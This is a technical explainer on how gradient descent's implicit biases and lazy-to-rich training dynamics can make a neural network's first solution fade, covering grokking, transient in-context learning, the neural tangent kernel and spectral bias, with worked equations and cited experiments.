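# How the early and late implicit biases of gradient descent can make a neural network's first solution fade

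## Early solutions, late solutions and what an implicit bias is

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training is a search for weights that make the function give the right outputs on a set of examples. This is almost always done by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Large networks have many more weights than the examples can determine, so many settings of the weights fit the examples equally well but give different outputs on new inputs. Usually a network reaches one such solution and improves on it. Occasionally there is a solution switch, in which the network keeps one solution for thousands of steps and then moves to a different one, even though the data and the training rule haven't changed.

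The best-known switch is grokking. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer (the network design behind most language models) to complete tables of arithmetic operations. One was division modulo 97, where results wrap round to stay between 0 and 96. The network was trained on half of the table, with each number presented as an abstract symbol. It got that half almost entirely right within 1,000 steps but showed very little ability to fill in the other half until about step 100,000. Near step 1,000,000 it filled in the other half almost perfectly too, which showed that a general solution had replaced the memorizing one.

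The opposite also happens. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave a transformer eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from them. Each of the 1,600 characters kept one label throughout training, so the network could also store the labels in its weights. The network first learned to copy. With much longer training, it lost that ability and came to rely on stored labels, while its training error kept falling.

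Power and colleagues ran the division experiment without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. In the runs where Singh and colleagues also left it out, copying faded. Gradient descent itself is therefore a natural place to look for the cause.

### Losses, logits and margins

The training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is a single number that measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on its training examples. Gradient descent repeats the update

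$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t),$$

where the gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ points in the direction of steepest increase and $\eta$ is the step size. Shrinking the steps toward zero turns this into gradient flow, the smooth path $d\theta/dt = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$. Theorists often work with gradient flow because it is easier to analyse, as Vardi (2022) explains in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. Practitioners mostly use rougher relatives. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and Adam, the optimizer in both experiments above, also rescales the step for each weight.

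Squared loss is the average of $(f(x_i) - y_i)^2$, where $f(x_i)$ is the network's output on example $i$ and $y_i$ is the target. When the network fits every example exactly, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so gradient descent stops.

Classifiers normally use cross-entropy loss instead. The network produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and the loss is $-\log p$ for the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the logits is $\mathrm{softmax}(z) - y$, where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) uses this form. A softmax probability never reaches exactly 1, so the gradient never reaches zero, even when the classifier makes no mistakes. With two classes, the loss is about 0.049 if the correct logit leads by 3 and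 about 0.0025 if it leads by 6. Accuracy is 100% in both cases, so a flat accuracy curve is poor evidence that training has finished.

Data are separable if some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. On separable data, cross-entropy usually has no minimum to arrive at. Scaling up the outputs of a correct classifier pushes the loss toward zero without ever getting it there. To compare classifiers one has to take the scale out, and this is easiest in a homogeneous network, for which $f(c\theta; x) = c^L f(\theta; x)$ for every $c > 0$ and some fixed $L$. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the margin is then

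$$\gamma(\theta) = \min_i \frac{y_i f(\theta; x_i)}{\|\theta\|^L},$$

which says how far the worst-classified example lies on the correct side once the size of the weights no longer counts. Networks built only from linear layers and ReLUs (units that output $\max\{0, z\}$) are homogeneous. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer, break the property, and so do bias terms beyond the first hidden layer. Transformers have skip connections, so theorems about homogeneous networks do not strictly cover either of the experiments above.

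Weight decay, in its simplest form, adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. Under gradient flow, this term shrinks every weight at a rate proportional to its size, so a weight stays large only if the gradient of the rest of the loss keeps counteracting this decay.

### An implicit bias in one equation

An explicit regularizer, such as weight decay, is a term or rule that someone adds to favour some solutions. An implicit bias is a preference for some solutions that comes from the training procedure and the parameterization, with no penalty term in the loss. Linear regression with more weights than examples shows the difference.

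Suppose there is one training example, with input $(1, 2)$ and target 5, and the model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Every point on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ is an exact fit: $(5, 0)$, $(3, 1)$, $(1, 2)$, $(-1, 3)$ and so on without end. The squared loss does not distinguish between them. Gradient descent does, because the gradient,

$$2(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)\,(1, 2),$$

is always a multiple of the training input. Weights that start at $(0, 0)$ can move only along the direction $(1, 2)$, and they meet the line of exact fits at $(1, 2)$. The path is perpendicular to the line, so this is also the exact fit with the smallest norm.

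The same argument holds for any number of weights and examples. Each gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero remain one throughout training, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows by induction. Only one exact fit has that form, and it is the one with the smallest norm. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) contrasts this with ridge regression, where the bias toward small norm doesn't come from the starting point alone.

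Ridge regression adds the penalty $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which moves the minimum to $\frac{5}{5+\lambda}(1, 2)$. This point approaches $(1, 2)$ as $\lambda$ shrinks, but for $\lambda = 0.5$ it predicts about 4.55 where the target is 5. The penalty slightly reduces accuracy but makes the starting point irrelevant. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows more generally that with a small penalty, gradient descent ends up within a distance of order $\lambda$ from the minimum-norm fit, wherever it began. Without the penalty, the result depends on the starting point. From $(4, 0)$, gradient descent stops at $(4.2, 0.4)$, the exact fit closest to that starting point.

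The solution also depends on the parameterization. Suppose we write each weight as $w_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$, start every $u_j$ and $v_j$ at the same value $\alpha$, and train the $u$'s and $v$'s. The model can still represent every linear predictor, and its first prediction is still zero. But Vardi's survey reports that as $\alpha$ goes to zero, gradient flow finds the fit with the smallest $|w_1| + |w_2|$, which in this example is $(0, 2.5)$. For very large $\alpha$ it finds $(1, 2)$ again. Both solutions fit the training example, but on the input $(1, 0)$ the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 1. A probe is a test set like this, on which two solutions that both fit the training data give different answers.

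An implicit bias can sometimes be written as an explicit penalty added to the loss. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for a function $\mathcal{R}$ such that minimizing $\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{R}$ gives the same result as training on $\mathcal{L}$ alone. For gradient descent stopped early, they recover a quadratic penalty on the weights, as theory predicts. But for a single ReLU neuron with squared loss, Vardi reports that no function of the weights can express the implicit bias except a trivial one that is constant away from zero.

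In the regression example, gradient descent converges to one fit and never switches to another. This shows that an implicit bias can select a solution without producing a switch, so explaining a switch requires something more.

### Five conditions

An explanation that relies on implicit biases alone has to show five things.

1. Room for two solutions: the training data allow both, and a probe tells them apart.
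2. An early preference: something leads the network to one of them first.
3. A continued pull: after the first solution fits, something keeps moving the weights toward the other.
4. Displacement: on the probe, the later solution replaces the earlier one and does not merely add to it.
5. Enough time: all this happens within the length of the run.

Singh and colleagues designed their data so that copying and recall both give the right label on every training sequence. They also built two probes. One relabels the characters at random as 0 or 1 in each sequence, so that only copying can beat the 50% expected from guessing. The other removes the ninth character from the context, so that only stored labels help. Accuracy on this recall probe rose very slowly, but such sequences never appeared in training, so the network may have stored many labels well before the probe could detect them. For grokking,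 the held-out half of the table serves as the probe. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used a finer measure. They chose tasks for which they could write down an ideal memorizing predictor and an ideal generalizing one, and tracked how far the network's outputs were from each during training.

The early preference is harder to explain, at least in the case of copying. Singh and colleagues do not know why copying emerges if it later fades. They suggest that quirks of the optimizer or favourable subnetworks in the random initial weights may be responsible. The theory of grokking is more developed. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) prove that large initial weights can keep a homogeneous network for a long time near a predictor that uses only its initial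 features. Whether that predictor generalizes depends on the data. They also constructed a reverse case, misgrokking, in which test accuracy is good at first and then collapses.

The regression example lacks this continued pull, because gradient flow on the squared loss stops moving the weights once they fit the data exactly. A late pull can come from the gradient of cross-entropy, which never quite vanishes, from the noise of small batches, from the finite step size, or from a penalty. Only the penalty is explicit. Step size counts as an implicit source because gradient descent cannot settle stably at a minimum whose sharpest curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, so larger steps rule out sharper solutions. Lyu and colleagues call the late bias in their main theorems implicit, but it comes from a small weight decay, which is an explicit regularizer under the definition above. They also report that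 a network learning modular addition without weight decay still generalizes perfectly in the end, but without the sudden jump.

Learning a second solution does not by itself explain why a network loses the first. Large language models, for example, can both recall facts and use their context. Singh and colleagues suspect that recall and copying compete for capacity inside the network. In their experiments, wider networks lost copying more slowly. When the researchers trained networks on data that only one strategy could solve, extra width reliably helped recall but did not consistently help copying. This suggests that the wider networks retained copying longer because the two strategies interfered less. Weight decay on the layers that probably store labels also slowed the loss of copying, while weight decay on the attention layers did not. Singh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.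 It is also indirect, because it is consistent with competition but does not show which weights the two strategies compete for.

The earlier study whose set-up Singh and colleagues adopted stopped at 500,000 steps, before copying had peaked, and on data like theirs it gave no sign that copying would fade. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. Training on more characters slowed the decline further. Power and colleagues likewise ran most of their experiments for 100,000 steps but extended the division run to a million. At 100,000 steps, that run would have looked like plain memorization.

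Some implicit biases are too slow to meet this condition in practice. For a linear classifier on separable data, the distance to the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks like $1/\log T$ after $T$ steps. If the distance were exactly $1/\log T$, it would take about 22,000 steps to come within 0.1 and nearly 500 million to come within 0.05. A probe may flip long before the weights come that close, so the slow rate counts against the explanation but doesn't settle whether it is right.

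### Equal fits and unfinished fits

Gradient descent can keep moving a network from its first solution toward a second for two reasons, which discussions of late training often conflate. One is an implicit bias toward some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. The other is that the first solution leaves the loss above its minimum and the second can reduce it further. In that case, no special bias is needed to explain the move to the second solution, but we still need to explain why the network learned the first solution at all.

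With squared loss and exact fits, it is easy to tell a switch that lowers the loss from one caused by an implicit bias, because the loss is either zero or it is not. With cross-entropy this is harder, because the loss never reaches exactly zero. Consider two linear classifiers that both get every training example right, with margins of 1 and 0.5. At weight norm 10, the loss on the worst example is about 0.00005 for the wider margin and 0.0067 for the narrower. Gradient flow can therefore lower the loss by turning toward the wider margin, which looks like ordinary loss reduction. Yet either classifier can bring the loss as close to zero as one likes by growing its weights, so the drift toward large margins is an implicit bias. A usable test is whether the network could have reached an equally low training loss by keeping its first solution and improving only that. If it could, the switch to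 the second solution reflects an implicit bias.

Some forms of transience clearly fail this test. Wurgaft and colleagues studied models trained on data from a limited set of tasks, where a predictor that has memorized the set does better on it than one prepared for any task of that type. The late move to memorization therefore lowers the loss, and they attribute the early preference for the generalizing solution to simplicity. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, go further and describe the generalizing solution as an underfitted version of the memorizing one, with error on the training tasks falling throughout the transition from generalizing to memorizing.

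Grokking looks more like a choice between solutions that fit the training data equally well, since a lookup table with large enough logits can also drive cross-entropy toward zero. It is less clear what favors the general solution. Small weight norms and late generalization often appear together, but researchers disagree about which causes which, as Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* A shrinking norm may bring the network to weights that generalize. Or the network may find an efficient general solution first, after which weight decay can shrink the weights without reducing accuracy. The division run had no weight decay, so an explicit penalty was not necessary there. But it used Adam, so several implicit biases remain possible causes.

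The handwritten characters are the hardest case to classify. Both strategies reach perfect training accuracy, which suggests that they fit equally well, but Singh and colleagues propose that copying leaves some loss behind. Attention, the operation by which a transformer looks up earlier parts of its input, never matches just one item, so a copied label may always be slightly less certain than a stored one. They had not tested this. Their experiments with weight decay are evidence against another explanation, that copying disappeared because of a bias toward the smallest weights that fit the data. With moderate weight decay, copying lasted for as long as they trained, and they infer from this that copying needs smaller weights than recall does. If so, a bias toward small weights would have preserved copying, and something else must have removed it. Measuring the lowest training loss that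 a network restricted to copying can reach on these data would help greatly in deciding whether copying disappeared because training was still reducing the loss.

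## Fitting with the initial features first and learning new features later

The leading explanation of the early preference in grokking is that a network's random initial weights already supply many features, and the network can often fit its training examples by recombining these features without changing them. Theorists call this the lazy or kernel regime. In the rich regime, training changes the features to suit the task. If a network fits the data lazily and changes its features only later, its first and last solutions can give very different answers on new inputs.

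### Training with frozen features

Write $\theta_0$ for the initial weights. Close to $\theta_0$, a smooth network is nearly linear in its weights:

$$f(\theta; x) \approx f(\theta_0; x) + \phi(x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0), \qquad \phi(x) = \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0; x).$$

The vector $\phi(x)$ has one entry per weight, and each entry measures how fast the output on $x$ changes as that weight changes. These entries are the initial features. They can be complicated functions of $x$, so the linearized network can still represent nonlinear functions of its input, but training it is linear regression on fixed features.

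The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how similar two inputs are in terms of these features: $K(x, x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. Take the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)^2$. Gradient flow moves the weights along $-\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)\,\phi(x_i)$, so the output on any input $x$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr).$$

An error on one training example therefore changes the output most on inputs that the kernel rates as similar to it.

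As in the linear regression example, the weights end at the exact fit closest to their starting point $\theta_0$. Suppose the initial output is zero, and let $K$ also stand for the matrix with entries $K(x_i, x_j)$. If this matrix is invertible, the final function is

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i K(x, x_i), \qquad c = K^{-1} y,$$

which is kernel regression with the NTK. The squared distance that the weights travel is $y^\top K^{-1} y$. The kernel also sets the pace. The part of the error that lies along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks like $e^{-\lambda t}$, so patterns with small eigenvalues take a long time to learn.

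Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out exactly how the choice of solution depends on the size of the initial weights in the model $w_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$, which the regression example used earlier. Call the common starting value of the $u$'s and $v$'s $s$ from here on, because $\alpha$ will stand for something else. The NTK at the start is $8s^2$ times the ordinary inner product of the inputs, so the lazy solution is the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. For the single training example $(1, 2)$ with target 5, their theorem gives

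$$w_1 = 2s^2 \sinh(\nu), \qquad w_2 = 2s^2 \sinh(2\nu),$$

with $\nu$ chosen so that $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. Starting from $s = 1$, training ends at about $(0.92, 2.04)$, close to the lazy solution $(1, 2)$. Starting from $s = 0.1$, it ends at $(0.16, 2.42)$, and from $s = 0.01$ at $(0.02, 2.49)$, close to the sparse solution $(0, 2.5)$.

The same formula describes the path, with $\nu$ growing from zero during training. While $\nu$ is small, $\sinh$ is nearly linear, so for every $s$ the weights first move in the direction $(1, 2)$. For $s = 0.1$ they leave that direction while both are still close to zero, long before the example is fitted. An early kernel phase gives a network a first solution only if it lasts until the data are roughly fitted. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) makes the same distinction. Any smooth model follows its linearization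 at the beginning, but the paper calls a model "lazy" only if it stays close to its linearization until training stops.

### What makes a network lazy

Chizat and colleagues derive a test from a single step of gradient descent. They compare the relative change in the loss with the relative change in the features. Training is lazy if the loss drops substantially while the features hardly change. For squared loss, a sufficient condition is that

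$$\kappa = \|f(\theta_0) - y\| \, \frac{\|D^2 f(\theta_0)\|}{\|D f(\theta_0)\|^2}$$

is much smaller than 1. Here $Df$ is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights, which contains the features, and $D^2 f$ says how quickly the features change as the weights move.

The most direct way to make $\kappa$ small is to multiply the network's output by a large constant $\alpha$. This multiplies both derivatives by $\alpha$, so $\kappa$ falls like $1/\alpha$ as long as the initial output stays bounded. Experimenters usually keep it bounded by training $\alpha\,(f(\theta; x) - f(\theta_0; x))$, which starts at zero. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$, training needs to change $f$ by only a thousandth of the label.

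Under squared loss, shrinking the labels has the same effect as scaling up the network's output, because $(\alpha f - y)^2 = \alpha^2 (f - y/\alpha)^2$. Enlarging the initial weights of a homogeneous network also has this effect. In a two-layer network, for example, doubling the weights quadruples the output scale.

Width works differently, because a very wide network can fit its data while each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) barely changes. Suppose a network adds up the contributions of $m$ hidden units and divides by $\sqrt{m}$. If each contribution moves by about $1/\sqrt{m}$, the output changes by an amount that doesn't depend on $m$. Chizat and colleagues note that dividing by $\sqrt{m}$ is essential, since the units keep moving however wide the network is if it divides by $m$ instead. Woodworth and colleagues add that width can produce the kernel regime even when the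 initial output shrinks toward zero, so laziness doesn't require a large initial output.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) bring these four methods together in *Position*, using a two-layer linear network that they can solve exactly. In each case, the result depends on the ratio of the suitably normalized initial weights to the size of the target. When this ratio is large, a small adjustment to every feature is enough to fit the target. When it is small, the features that already point the right way grow faster than the rest and come to dominate.

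It is less clear whether practical networks start out lazy. Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary training gave test accuracies of 89.7% and 91.0%, while training in the lazy regime gave 61.7% and 56.7%. The lazy networks also failed to fit their training data, reaching accuracies of only 61.0% and 55.0% on it, because many directions in the kernel have tiny eigenvalues. Successful image networks evidently don't finish training in the lazy regime, but they may still begin near it, since Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initializations put deep ReLU networks at its edge.

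### When the linear approximation fails

A lazy network may never leave the lazy regime. For squared loss, Chizat and colleagues prove that if the initial features can fit any labels near the starting outputs and $\alpha$ is large enough, the network converges to an exact fit and stays within a distance of order $1/\alpha$ of its linearization forever. Training longer doesn't change this, because the gradient vanishes at the exact fit.

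With cross-entropy on separable data, the outputs never stop growing, so the weights eventually move too far from $\theta_0$ for a linear approximation around it to hold. Weight decay also makes the approximation fail, because it keeps pulling the weights away from $\theta_0$. Under squared loss without weight decay, only the network's remaining error can move the weights far enough for the approximation to fail.

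*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact solution for a case of this kind. Its smallest network has one linear hidden unit, $f(x) = a\,w\cdot x$, with an output weight $a$ and a vector of input weights $w$. If both layers have learning rate 1, gradient flow keeps the difference $\delta = a^2 - \|w\|^2$ constant. When $\delta$ is very negative, $w$ is much larger than $a$, which makes the gradient for $a$ much larger than the gradient for $w$. Gradient flow therefore first adjusts $a$ until the network fits the data as well as it can with the initial direction of $w$, and only then turns $w$ toward the target direction.

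If $r$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and a target vector of length 1, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, this slow phase follows

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{r(1 - r^2)}{|\delta|}.$$

Going from $r = 0.1$ to $r = 0.9$ takes about $3|\delta|$ units of time, while the first fit takes about $1/|\delta|$. With $|\delta| = 10$, these times are roughly 30 and 0.1 units. A larger imbalance makes the first phase shorter and the delay before the second much longer. But the first fit leaves a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(1 - r^2)$, and this remaining error turns $w$.

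For two-layer ReLU networks with large first-layer weights, Kunin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. If the initial hidden units can fit the data, the network only changes the size of their contributions, not its features. A delayed rich phase follows only if there are too few units to fit the data, and even then it isn't guaranteed. Chizat and colleagues show that when the initial features can't fit the data, a large enough $\alpha$ can leave gradient flow stuck at a local minimum with some error remaining. A late switch under squared loss therefore requires an intermediate setting, lazy enough for a first fit but not so lazy that the features never change.

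### A model that groks without weight decay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, built a small regression problem in which they could follow this process. The inputs are vectors of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance $1/D$. The network has $N$ hidden units with weight vectors $w_i$, and the output weights are all fixed at 1:

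$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i=1}^N \sigma(w_i \cdot x), \quad \sigma(h) = h + \frac{\epsilon}{2} h^2, \quad y(x) = \frac{1}{2} (\beta_\star \cdot x)^2.$$

The target $y$ is purely quadratic and depends on the input only through one direction, $\beta_\star$. The multiplier $\alpha$ controls how lazy the network is. The number $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the quadratic part of each unit, and so controls how well the network's initial features suit the target.

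Two averages over the hidden units determine the whole function. With $\bar{w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i$ and $M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i w_i^\top$,

$$f(x) = \alpha\, \bar{w}\cdot x + \frac{\alpha\epsilon}{2}\, x^\top M x.$$

At the start of training, a wide network has the NTK $K(x, x') = x\cdot x' + \epsilon^2 (x\cdot x')^2$. Over the input distribution, linear functions have eigenvalue $1/D$ under this kernel, while most quadratic functions, such as $x_1 x_2$, have eigenvalue only $2\epsilon^2/D^2$. With $D = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the lazy network learns linear functions 200 times faster than these quadratic ones, although the target has no linear part.

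A lazy network would need on the order of $D^2$ examples to learn the quadratic target, while a network that learns features can learn it from roughly $D$. Between these sample sizes, a network can learn the target only by learning new features. Kumar and colleagues expected grokking in this range and observed it there.

The test error splits into three terms:

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{|\beta_\star|^2}{D} - \frac{\alpha\epsilon}{D}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,M\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2D^2}\left\|\alpha\epsilon M - \beta_\star\beta_\star^\top\right\|_F^2 + \frac{\alpha^2}{D}|\bar{w}|^2.$$

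The first measures the error in the quadratic part's overall size, the second measures the error in its direction, and the third measures the size of the network's linear part. All three are zero when $M = \beta_\star\beta_\star^\top/(\alpha\epsilon)$ and $\bar{w} = 0$. The hidden weight vectors then all lie along $\beta_\star$, some pointing one way and some the other, so their linear parts cancel.

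In a run with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, the training loss fell while the test loss at first rose. The third term accounted for the rise. With limited examples, a linear function can match many of the labels by chance, and the network used its strong linear features to fit them this way. After one or two thousand epochs (passes through the training data), $M$ began to align with $\beta_\star$, the linear part shrank and the test loss came down.

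The number of training examples had the predicted effect. With 50 examples, the network kept its linear function and never generalized. With 120, the linear part rose and then fell, and the network grokked. With 500, chance matches were too weak to matter, and training and test loss fell together.

Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. At very large $\alpha$ the network stayed close to kernel regression and its final test loss was poor. Lowering $\epsilon$ also lengthened the delay but improved the final result. Kumar and colleagues explain that a network with worse initial features has to learn better ones.

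They also varied the difficulty while keeping $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ fixed, by using eigenvectors of the initial NTK matrix as labels. The match between a kernel and a set of labels can be measured by $y^\top K y / (\|K\|_F \|y\|^2)$, which for an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue divided by $\|K\|_F$. Labels from the top eigenvector led to immediate generalization, labels from the 70th led to grokking, and with labels from the 100th the network never generalized from the same amount of data.

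### Modular arithmetic, digits and a transformer

The polynomial problem is convenient for theory, but it was designed to show the effect. Kumar and colleagues therefore also trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using 90% of all pairs for training. They again used squared loss and plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network grokked, and its weight norm grew during training, as it had in the polynomial problem. Both results are counterexamples to the view that grokking requires the weights to shrink.

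The loss curves also help distinguish equal fits from unfinished fits. In a run of this kind, training accuracy reached 100% after about 2,000 epochs, when the training loss was still about 0.06. Test loss dropped below that level after 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, which is also when test accuracy rose. Training loss continued toward zero throughout. The network still had loss to reduce after it classified every training example correctly, and learning better features was a way to do so.

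Liu and colleagues had produced grokking on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, by enlarging the initial weights. In their next test, Kumar and colleagues kept those large weights but reduced the output scale $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.0001$, the delay in generalization disappeared. If the weight norm itself had caused the delay, changing only the output scale should not have removed it. The result fits the idea that large initial weights delay generalization by making the network lazy.

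They also reproduced the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had trained on modular addition, with cross-entropy and AdamW, a version of Adam that includes weight decay. Again, a smaller $\alpha$ removed the delay and a larger one lengthened it. Raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 at $\alpha = 0.5$ eliminated grokking, and then raising $\alpha$ to 1.4 brought it back. They interpret this to mean that weight decay drives the network out of the lazy regime, while a large $\alpha$ keeps it there.

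A further test, in which one network learns to imitate another, is weak evidence. The dramatic delay in the accuracy curves depended on how close an answer had to be to count as correct. Kumar and colleagues themselves note that the training and test losses fell together.

Changing the balance between layers gives separate evidence. Kunin and colleagues found that in nonlinear networks, making later layers larger at initialization speeds up learning in earlier ones, so that features change quickly. This initialization also made a transformer trained on modular arithmetic grok sooner. Nam and colleagues conclude that grokking is a symptom of a poor, lazy initialization, and that starting in the rich regime can prevent it.

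### The problem with the output multiplier

The transformer experiment is the weakest of these tests, because changing $\alpha$ changes more than laziness. Kumar and colleagues set the learning rate to $\eta_0/\alpha^2$ so that they could compare runs with different $\alpha$. With this rule, the output starts changing at the same speed in every run if the network is trained by gradient descent on squared loss and its initial output is zero. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) shows that the rule doesn't carry over to AdamW and cross-entropy.

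Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. If $\alpha$ multiplies all the gradients, the factor largely cancels, and the step depends mainly on the learning rate. Setting the learning rate to $\eta_0/\alpha^2$ therefore gives runs with small $\alpha$ larger steps. It also strengthens their weight decay, because common implementations of AdamW shrink the weights at each step by the learning rate times the decay coefficient. At $\alpha = 0.15$, where grokking vanished in the transformer, the rule raises both the step size and the effective decay about 44-fold.

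Singh, Misra and Orvieto trained a similar one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Larger $\alpha$ again slowed generalization under the $1/\alpha^2$ rule, but sped it up when they held the learning rate at 0.001. They suggest that with the learning rate fixed, $\alpha$ acts mainly by sharpening the softmax probabilities.

The objection also offers a simpler explanation for the opposing effects of $\alpha$ and weight decay. If those runs followed the $1/\alpha^2$ rule, their effective decay was proportional to the coefficient divided by $\alpha^2$. This ratio was 4 in the first run, which grokked; 20 in the second, which generalized without delay; and about 2.6 in the third, which grokked again. Grokking could have returned because the effective decay was weak again.

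Output scale may still be related to laziness despite the reversed pattern. Singh, Misra and Orvieto kept the learning rate fixed so that weight updates would be about the same size in every run. But a network is lazy when its weights need to move less to produce the same change in output, so equal weight updates don't make the comparison neutral. With AdamW, the output initially moves at a speed proportional to $\alpha$ times the learning rate. A fixed learning rate therefore makes the output move faster in runs with large $\alpha$, while the $1/\alpha^2$ rule makes it move slower. A learning rate of $\eta_0/\alpha$, with the decay coefficient raised in proportion to $\alpha$, would make the comparison fairer.

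The two groups largely agree on the more direct question of whether the transformer follows its linearization at all. Singh, Misra and Orvieto tracked the transformer's vectors just before its logits and found that the structure of these vectors on the training data changed continuously, with no long period in which the features stayed fixed. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues report that their transformer stopped following its linearization early in training and still grokked. They conclude that the lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

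If the transformer's first solution isn't a lazy one, training must favour it for some other reason. Singh, Misra and Orvieto suggest that the network initially relies on the length of its internal vectors and makes too little use of their direction. When they normalized the vectors entering the transformer's feedforward layers, the training loss rose sharply, most of all while the network was memorizing. Building this normalization into the network made it generalize sooner. Their results come only from transformers that learn modular addition with adaptive optimizers, so they don't bear on the experiments with plain gradient descent.

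### What survives of the lazy-to-rich account

In a weaker version of the account, the features need not be frozen at first, and the network only has to fit its training data faster than it learns the features that generalize. Lyle and colleagues found evidence for this version, again using a small transformer and modular addition. Almost all their networks fit the training set within about a thousand steps. Raising the learning rate relative to the size of the weights could then induce grokking at any point in training, and the learning rates that did so also made the features change faster. These results show that faster feature change and generalization occur together, but they don't explain why features eventually change without intervention.

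The stricter version remains convincing for small networks trained by gradient descent on squared loss. In this setting, it predicts that the early solution will be kernel regression with the initial NTK, while most explanations of solution switches cannot specify the early solution in advance. It also meets the time condition well, since researchers can lengthen or shorten the delay by changing the output scale, how well the features match the target, or the balance between layers.

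The polynomial model shows how the new solution displaces the old one. Under squared loss, the linear and quadratic parts of the output must add up to the label. Once the quadratic part begins to fit the labels, keeping the old linear part would make the total too large, so the gradient that builds the quadratic part also removes the linear part. Cross-entropy doesn't limit the total in this way, because outputs that overshoot in the correct direction reduce the loss further.

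The network's continued movement away from its first solution is harder to attribute to an implicit bias. In the squared-loss experiments, the network leaves that solution because some training error remains and gradient descent continues to reduce it. Laziness determines which solution comes first and how long it lasts.

The mechanism also doesn't require the later solution to be better. A network whose initial features suit the task generalizes at once, as happened with labels from the top eigenvector, and feature learning could in principle make it worse. Lyu and colleagues constructed their case of misgrokking along these lines. The experiments with polynomials, digits and modular arithmetic all go from a poor first solution to a better one. In the polynomial problem, networks with better initial features (a larger $\epsilon$) generalized sooner but ended with a higher test loss. This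 was because there was less pressure to move beyond their first solution, not because they lost a good one.

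## How a fixed-feature model generalizes first and memorizes later

Turnbull and Simon found models with completely fixed features that learn a general solution and then lose it, so this kind of fading doesn't require feature learning. This is surprising because a network in the lazy regime would seem unable to switch solutions, since its features stay the same and squared loss leads it to an exact fit. The fading depends on the order in which such models learn the parts of their target.

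### Large eigenvalues first

As the previous section noted, a lazy network's error along each eigenvector of the NTK shrinks at a rate set by the eigenvalue. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) derives the same rule for any model with fixed features and unlimited training data. The eigenvectors then become functions of the input, called eigenfunctions. Let $f^*$ be the best predictor on the training distribution. If $f^* = \sum_k c_k \phi_k$, where the eigenfunction $\phi_k$ has eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, and the output starts at zero, then

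$$f_t = \sum_k \bigl(1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}\bigr)\, c_k \phi_k.$$

Each component grows to its final size independently of the others, and the components with the largest eigenvalues reach their final size first. This implicit bias is called spectral bias.

Adding training examples has a similar effect to training for longer. In the approximation that Turnbull and Simon use, a kernel method fitted to $n$ examples learns a fraction $\lambda_k/(\lambda_k + \zeta)$ of component $k$, where $\zeta$ falls as $n$ grows. Without a ridge penalty, these fractions add up to $n$, so $n$ examples are enough to learn roughly the $n$ components with the largest eigenvalues. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) derives the same ordering for noiseless data, where the error in a component falls faster with $n$ if its eigenvalue is larger.

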